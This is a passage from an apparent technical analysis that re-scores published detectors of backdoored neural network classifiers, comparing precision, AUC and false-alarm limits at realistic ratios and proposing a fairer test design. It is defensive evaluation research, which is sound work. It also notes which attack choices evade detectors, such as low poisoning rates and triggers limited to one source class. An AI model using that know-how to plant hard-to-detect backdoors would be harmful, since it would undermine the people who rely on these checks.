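The precision formula uses a detector's TPR and FPR from a balanced test to calculate what share of its alarms would be correct at another ratio of clean to backdoored models. Xu and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues each report their main results at a single ratio, so this calculation is the simplest way to compare their detectors at realistic ratios.

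### Precision at 50%, 1% and 0.1%

Zhang and colleagues tested several detectors against a patch trigger that works only on images from one source class. In the table below, BARBIE represents training on clean models alone and MNTD represents balanced training. FreeEagle uses reconstructed internal representations to examine one network at a time, but its threshold came from both clean and backdoored models.

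| Detector and dataset | TPR | FPR | Precision at 50% prevalence | at 1% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARBIE, CIFAR-10 | 92.84% | 3.65% | 96% | 20% | 2.5% |
| BARBIE, road signs | 100% | 0.29% | 99.7% | 78% | 26% |
| FreeEagle, CIFAR-10 | 65.75% | 8.22% | 89% | 7% | 0.8% |
| FreeEagle, road signs | 73.02% | 6.35% | 92% | 10% | 1.1% |
| MNTD, CIFAR-10 | 46.11% | 52.89% | 47% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
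| MNTD, road signs | 68.33% | 31.11% | 69% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

BARBIE looks almost equally good on the two datasets in a balanced test. At a prevalence of 0.1%, however, its precision is ten times higher on road signs, and nearly all of this difference comes from its lower false positive rate there. Given 10,000 classifiers, ten of them backdoored, it would flag about 374 and catch nine of the ten on CIFAR-10, compared with about 39 flagged and all ten caught on road signs.

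These figures apply when BARBIE's reference models are all clean. When 5% of them were backdoored, the TPR on CIFAR-10 fell to 91.67% and the FPR rose to 5.39%. At 1% prevalence, precision would then be 15% instead of 20%.

For FreeEagle and five other rivals, Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that caught the most backdoored models while keeping the FPR below 5%. A detector with a 5% FPR that caught every backdoored model would have a precision of only 17% at 1% prevalence and 2% at 0.1%. FreeEagle's FPR also exceeded 5% on models that were not used to choose the threshold.

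The comparison may be unfair to MNTD. Its threshold in these tests was probably the median score, which changes with the mix of models, but re-scoring assumes a fixed threshold. The MNTD rows therefore reflect an unsuitable threshold as much as balanced training. On CIFAR-10, MNTD's precision is lower than the prevalence of backdoored models, so a defender would do better to pick models at random.

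F1 also falls when it is recalculated at realistic ratios. In one test on CIFAR-10, BARBIE had a TPR of 100%, an FPR of 3.65% and an F1 of 98.74%. That F1 is consistent with a test set of 140 clean and 200 backdoored models. With the same TPR and FPR, F1 would be 36% if 1% of models were backdoored and 5% if 0.1% were.

Malware researchers had met this problem earlier. In 2019, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues published TESSERACT, a framework for testing Android malware classifiers. They argued that unrealistic shares of malware and training on apps newer than those in the test had inflated published results. In 2022, Arp, Quiring and colleagues listed neglect of base rates among the common pitfalls of machine learning for computer security. Malware researchers can correct the ratio by collecting more harmless apps, which exist in huge numbers, but backdoor researchers usually have to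 train each extra clean model.

### What an AUC implies at a low FPR

Xu and colleagues report AUCs, so re-scoring their results requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common one is that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width. If d is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

TPR = Φ(d − z)

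Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the clean average. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two random scores, and their difference varies more than either score alone.

Balanced MNTD had an average AUC of about 97% in its nine main tests, which corresponds to a d of 2.66. An FPR of 1% requires a z of 2.33, so the TPR is Φ(2.66 − 2.33), or 63%. At an FPR of 0.1%, z is 3.09 and the TPR falls to 33%.

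| AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR and 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 30% | 10% | 9% |
| 95% | 75% | 50% | 22% | 18% |
| 97% | 84% | 63% | 33% | 25% |
| 99% | 95% | 83% | 58% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% | 90% | 47% |

Small differences between high AUCs matter a lot here. Increasing the AUC from 97% to 99% raises the share of backdoored models caught at the strictest threshold from a third to well over half.

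The same formulas allow a fairer comparison between MNTD and BARBIE. Xu and colleagues reported MNTD AUCs on CIFAR-10 of 91.95% for pasted triggers and 95.45% for blended ones. At BARBIE's FPR of 3.65%, balanced MNTD would catch about 58% and 72% of the backdoored models. BARBIE caught 100% and 97.6% of models backdoored with similar triggers that work on images of any class. BARBIE is clearly ahead, but it needs access to the network's internals, while MNTD uses only query responses. The two papers also used different networks.

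Assuming that clean and backdoored models' scores have equal widths is convenient, but the assumption matters most at low FPRs. Suppose the AUC stays at 97%. If backdoored models' scores vary twice as much as clean models' scores, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is 71%. If clean models' scores vary twice as much instead, the TPR is 2%. A public repository may well be closer to the second case, since its clean models come from many suppliers who train in different ways.

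Real scores can depart far from the bell-curve assumption. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that locate and label the objects in a photograph. Its detector, DistScan, measures how much the frequencies of the classes a model predicts differ from those in its training data. In one test, DistScan had an AUC of 91% and caught 15 of 18 backdoored models without flagging any of 18 clean ones. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with that AUC would have an FPR of about 18% when catching that many. The three missed models ranked among the clean ones, which lowered the AUC but added no false positives at the threshold used.

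In the same experiments, an older method called MIA had an AUC of 0% against an attack that makes the model report objects that aren't there, which means its ranking was completely reversed. A similar reversal might explain some of one-class MNTD's scores of "50% or less". Reversing MIA's scores would have given a perfect ranking on that attack, but would have lowered its AUC on a different attack from 91% to 9%.

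### OCGEC against balanced MNTD

Jiang and colleagues did not include balanced MNTD in their tests of OCGEC, but six combinations of task and attack appear in both their paper and Xu and colleagues' paper, so readers can compare the published results.

| Task and attack | OCGEC, published AUC | Balanced MNTD, published AUC | OCGEC's AUC if its figure is an accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour pictures, pasted | 93.36% | 91.95% | 98.3% |
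| Colour pictures, blended | 85.94% | 95.45% | 93.6% |
| Colour pictures, all-to-all | 92.38% | 98.62% | not applicable |
| Spoken commands, pasted | 94.53% | 99.90% | 98.8% |
| Spoken commands, blended | 91.41% | 99.83% | 97.3% |
| Film reviews, pasted | 93.75% | 89.23% | 98.5% |

In the published figures, balanced MNTD leads in four tests by 5 to 10 points, and OCGEC leads in two by 1.4 and 4.5 points. The 1.4-point lead could easily be due to chance, because OCGEC's score, measured on 256 test models, has a margin of error of about three points either way.

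The last column allows for the fact that most of OCGEC's figures are probably accuracies, as explained earlier; only the all-to-all figure doesn't fit that pattern. Accuracy is normally lower than the AUC for the same scores because it depends on one threshold. With equal bell curves and a threshold midway between them, the accuracy is Φ(d / 2), so we can solve for d and then calculate the AUC. Balanced MNTD still leads in the same four tests, but three of the leads shrink to between one and three points. If OCGEC's threshold was badly placed, its true AUCs would be higher than these estimates, and some of those leads could reverse.

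The comparison also depends on the version of MNTD. Xu and colleagues' robust version, which pairs tuned queries with a random classifier, scored above OCGEC's published figures on pasted triggers in colour pictures (96.97%) and on film reviews (96.81%). It scored slightly below OCGEC on blended triggers in colour pictures (84.39%).

Five rival methods appear in both papers, but their scores in the OCGEC paper are a poor guide to whether one set of tests was harder than the other. In the all-to-all test on road signs, four of the five scored within one point of what Xu and colleagues had reported for handwritten digits. This adds to the earlier doubt about whether the OCGEC paper's scores for rival methods are independent.

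Even perfectly reliable figures would not show whether a performance difference between OCGEC and MNTD came from the representation or the training data, because OCGEC uses weights and MNTD uses query responses. Xu and colleagues' own comparison, in which balanced training did better in 15 of 16 tests, at least used the same kind of input for both versions.

### False alarms that small tests miss

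If a detector's true FPR is f, the chance of no false alarms among n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. When a test produces no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence limit on the FPR is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Upper limit on the FPR | Precision at that limit, 1% prevalence | at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4% | 0.4% |
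| 18 | 15% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 30% | 4% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 46% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 91% | 50% |

The precisions are for a detector that catches every backdoored model. Jiang and colleagues used 128 clean models in their main tests, and Xu and colleagues used 256. Some recent papers use far fewer.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, trained ten clean models per dataset and ran each detector five times on each model, with different random starting points, so their results are percentages of 50 trials. PT-RED, a form of trigger inversion, raised no false alarms on a 40-class set of photographs. With 50 separate models, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would have been 5.8%, but with ten models it is as high as 26% if repeated runs on the same model always agree. If those runs have a correlation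 of ρ, the 50 trials are equivalent to roughly 50/(1 + 4ρ) separate models, or about 17 if ρ is 0.5.

Yang and colleagues' other results are a reason not to rely on that zero. PT-RED raised false alarms in 38% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 58% on road signs. Neural Cleanse detected a simple patch attack on the 40-class photographs in every trial, but it also flagged clean models in 90% of trials. Its precision at a prevalence of 1% would be 1.1%, hardly better than choosing at random. The best detector overall had FPRs of 4%, 14% and 12% on the three datasets. With an FPR of 12%, precision at a prevalence of 1% can't exceed 8%.

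DistScan's FPR was zero in 11 of 12 tests. Wang and colleagues had 18 clean models for each combination of dataset and architecture, so one false alarm would have raised the FPR by 5.56 percentage points. The three attacks on each combination shared the same 18 models, so the 12 tests used 72 different clean models rather than 216.

They also set each method's threshold to maximise its accuracy on the test models themselves. With 18 models of each kind, a detector that assigns random scores would then average 59% accuracy rather than 50%. For one combination, DistScan's FPR was 5.56% against one attack and zero against the other two, although the clean models were the same. The threshold must therefore have changed with the attack, which isn't possible for a defender who doesn't know the attack. Wang and colleagues separately tried choosing the threshold from clean models alone, which is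 closer to what a defender would do.

Some headline results involve no clean models. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) fits a small adapter towards each class of a suspect model and uses the size and direction of the weight change to predict the attacker's target class. The prediction was right for 86.7% of backdoored models, but this figure isn't enough to calculate an FPR or precision.

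AUCs from small tests are just as uncertain. MNTD's AUCs on unfamiliar architectures range from 81% to 90%, but each was measured on only 16 clean and 16 backdoored models, so each has a margin of error of roughly 11 to 15 points. These results show that MNTD works to some extent on unfamiliar architectures, but not which architectures are harder.

The same uncertainty affects BARBIE's re-scored precision. Its FPR on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about five false alarms among 140 clean models, so the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 8.1%. The precision at a prevalence of 1% is then between 10% and 45%, with 20% as the best estimate. On road signs, the FPR of 0.29% matches two false alarms in 700 checks (five repeats with 140 models each), but those checks draw on only 200 clean models. Even if one model caused both alarms, the true FPR could be about 2.4%, which would reduce the precision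 from 78% to 30% at a prevalence of 1%, and from 26% to 4% at 0.1%.

A test on 3,000 clean models supports the claim that a detector's FPR is below 0.1% only if the detector flags none of them. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05% would flag at least one 78% of the time. If it flags one, supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 clean models in total, and if it flags two, about 6,300.

### A fair test of the two approaches

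A fair comparison would give both detectors the same representation and the same clean models. If the representation is query responses, only balanced training can use backdoored models to tune the queries. The tester could therefore run both detectors on one fixed set of random queries, then run each on its own tuned queries. If the one-class detector fell behind only with tuned queries, the tuning would explain the gap. One-class training also needs half as many shadow models, so the comparison should include a further run of the one-class detector with 4,096 clean models, which would take about as much compute to train as MNTD's balanced set.

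The tester should hold out whole types of attack, both from the balanced detector's training and from the choice of settings for either detector. OCGEC's stopping rule violated the second condition, and BARBIE's settings may have too. New attacks provide a natural version of this test, similar to TESSERACT's rule about time. Balanced MNTD detected the latent attack well, even though Xu and colleagues note that the attack appeared after they first proposed MNTD and that they didn't adapt the detector to it.

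Some of the attacks should be as weak as they can be while still working reliably. Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a reliable backdoor, which for a simple patch on CIFAR-10 was 0.1% of the training images. At that rate, a trigger-inversion method called UNICORN detected 54% of backdoored models, compared with a published 95% at a rate of 5%. Arazzi and Nocera, also using CIFAR-10, recovered 96% of target classes at a poisoning rate of 20% but 42% at 1%. Xu and colleagues drew the rates for their main attacks and their shadow models from 5% to 50%, so MNTD's published AUCs may overstate how well it detects a careful attacker's backdoors. It is unknown whether low poisoning rates would hurt one-class detectors more or less than balanced ones.

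Attackers can also limit which images respond to the trigger. Yang and colleagues also pasted the trigger onto images from other classes but left those labels correct, so the model learned to misbehave only on the chosen source class. On CIFAR-10, this lowered their best detector's success against a simple patch from 96% to 70%.

The clean test models should come from more than one source. When Xu and colleagues trained their shadow models on a different collection of photographs, matched by hand to CIFAR-10's ten classes, the AUC for pasted triggers fell from 91.95% to 83.41%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the TPR at an FPR of 1% would fall from 37% to 17%. Xu and colleagues give no corresponding result for the one-class version.

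The tester would then set thresholds on separate calibration models and report each detector's TPR at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%. Training 5,000 clean test models would take about 17 hours for digit classifiers, at 12 seconds each, but would be impractical for networks that take a day each. For those networks, the tester could aim to confirm an FPR of at most 1%, which takes about 300 clean models if the detector flags none of them, and not claim a precision at 0.1% prevalence.

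Suppose a detector catches 160 of 200 backdoored models and flags 2 of 5,000 clean ones. Its TPR is 80%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 85%. Its FPR is 0.04%, with a 95% interval from 0.005% to 0.14%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the best estimate of its precision is 67%, but the lowest TPR and highest FPR in those intervals give 34%, while the highest TPR and lowest FPR give 95%. Reporting a single precision figure would hide this range, which is wide even after a test with thousands of models.

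Because both detectors inspect the same models, the tester can learn more from where they disagree than from their separate totals. Suppose the balanced detector catches 160 of the 200 backdoored models and the one-class detector catches 150. If the balanced detector catches all 150 of those plus ten more, a result that one-sided would arise by chance only about once in 500 tries. If instead the balanced detector catches 40 that the one-class detector misses, and misses 30 that it catches, a gap of ten or more would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. In that case a defender might prefer to run both and flag any model that either detector flags, which would catch 190 of the 200. If each detector has an FPR of 0.1%, the combined FPR would be at most 0.2%.
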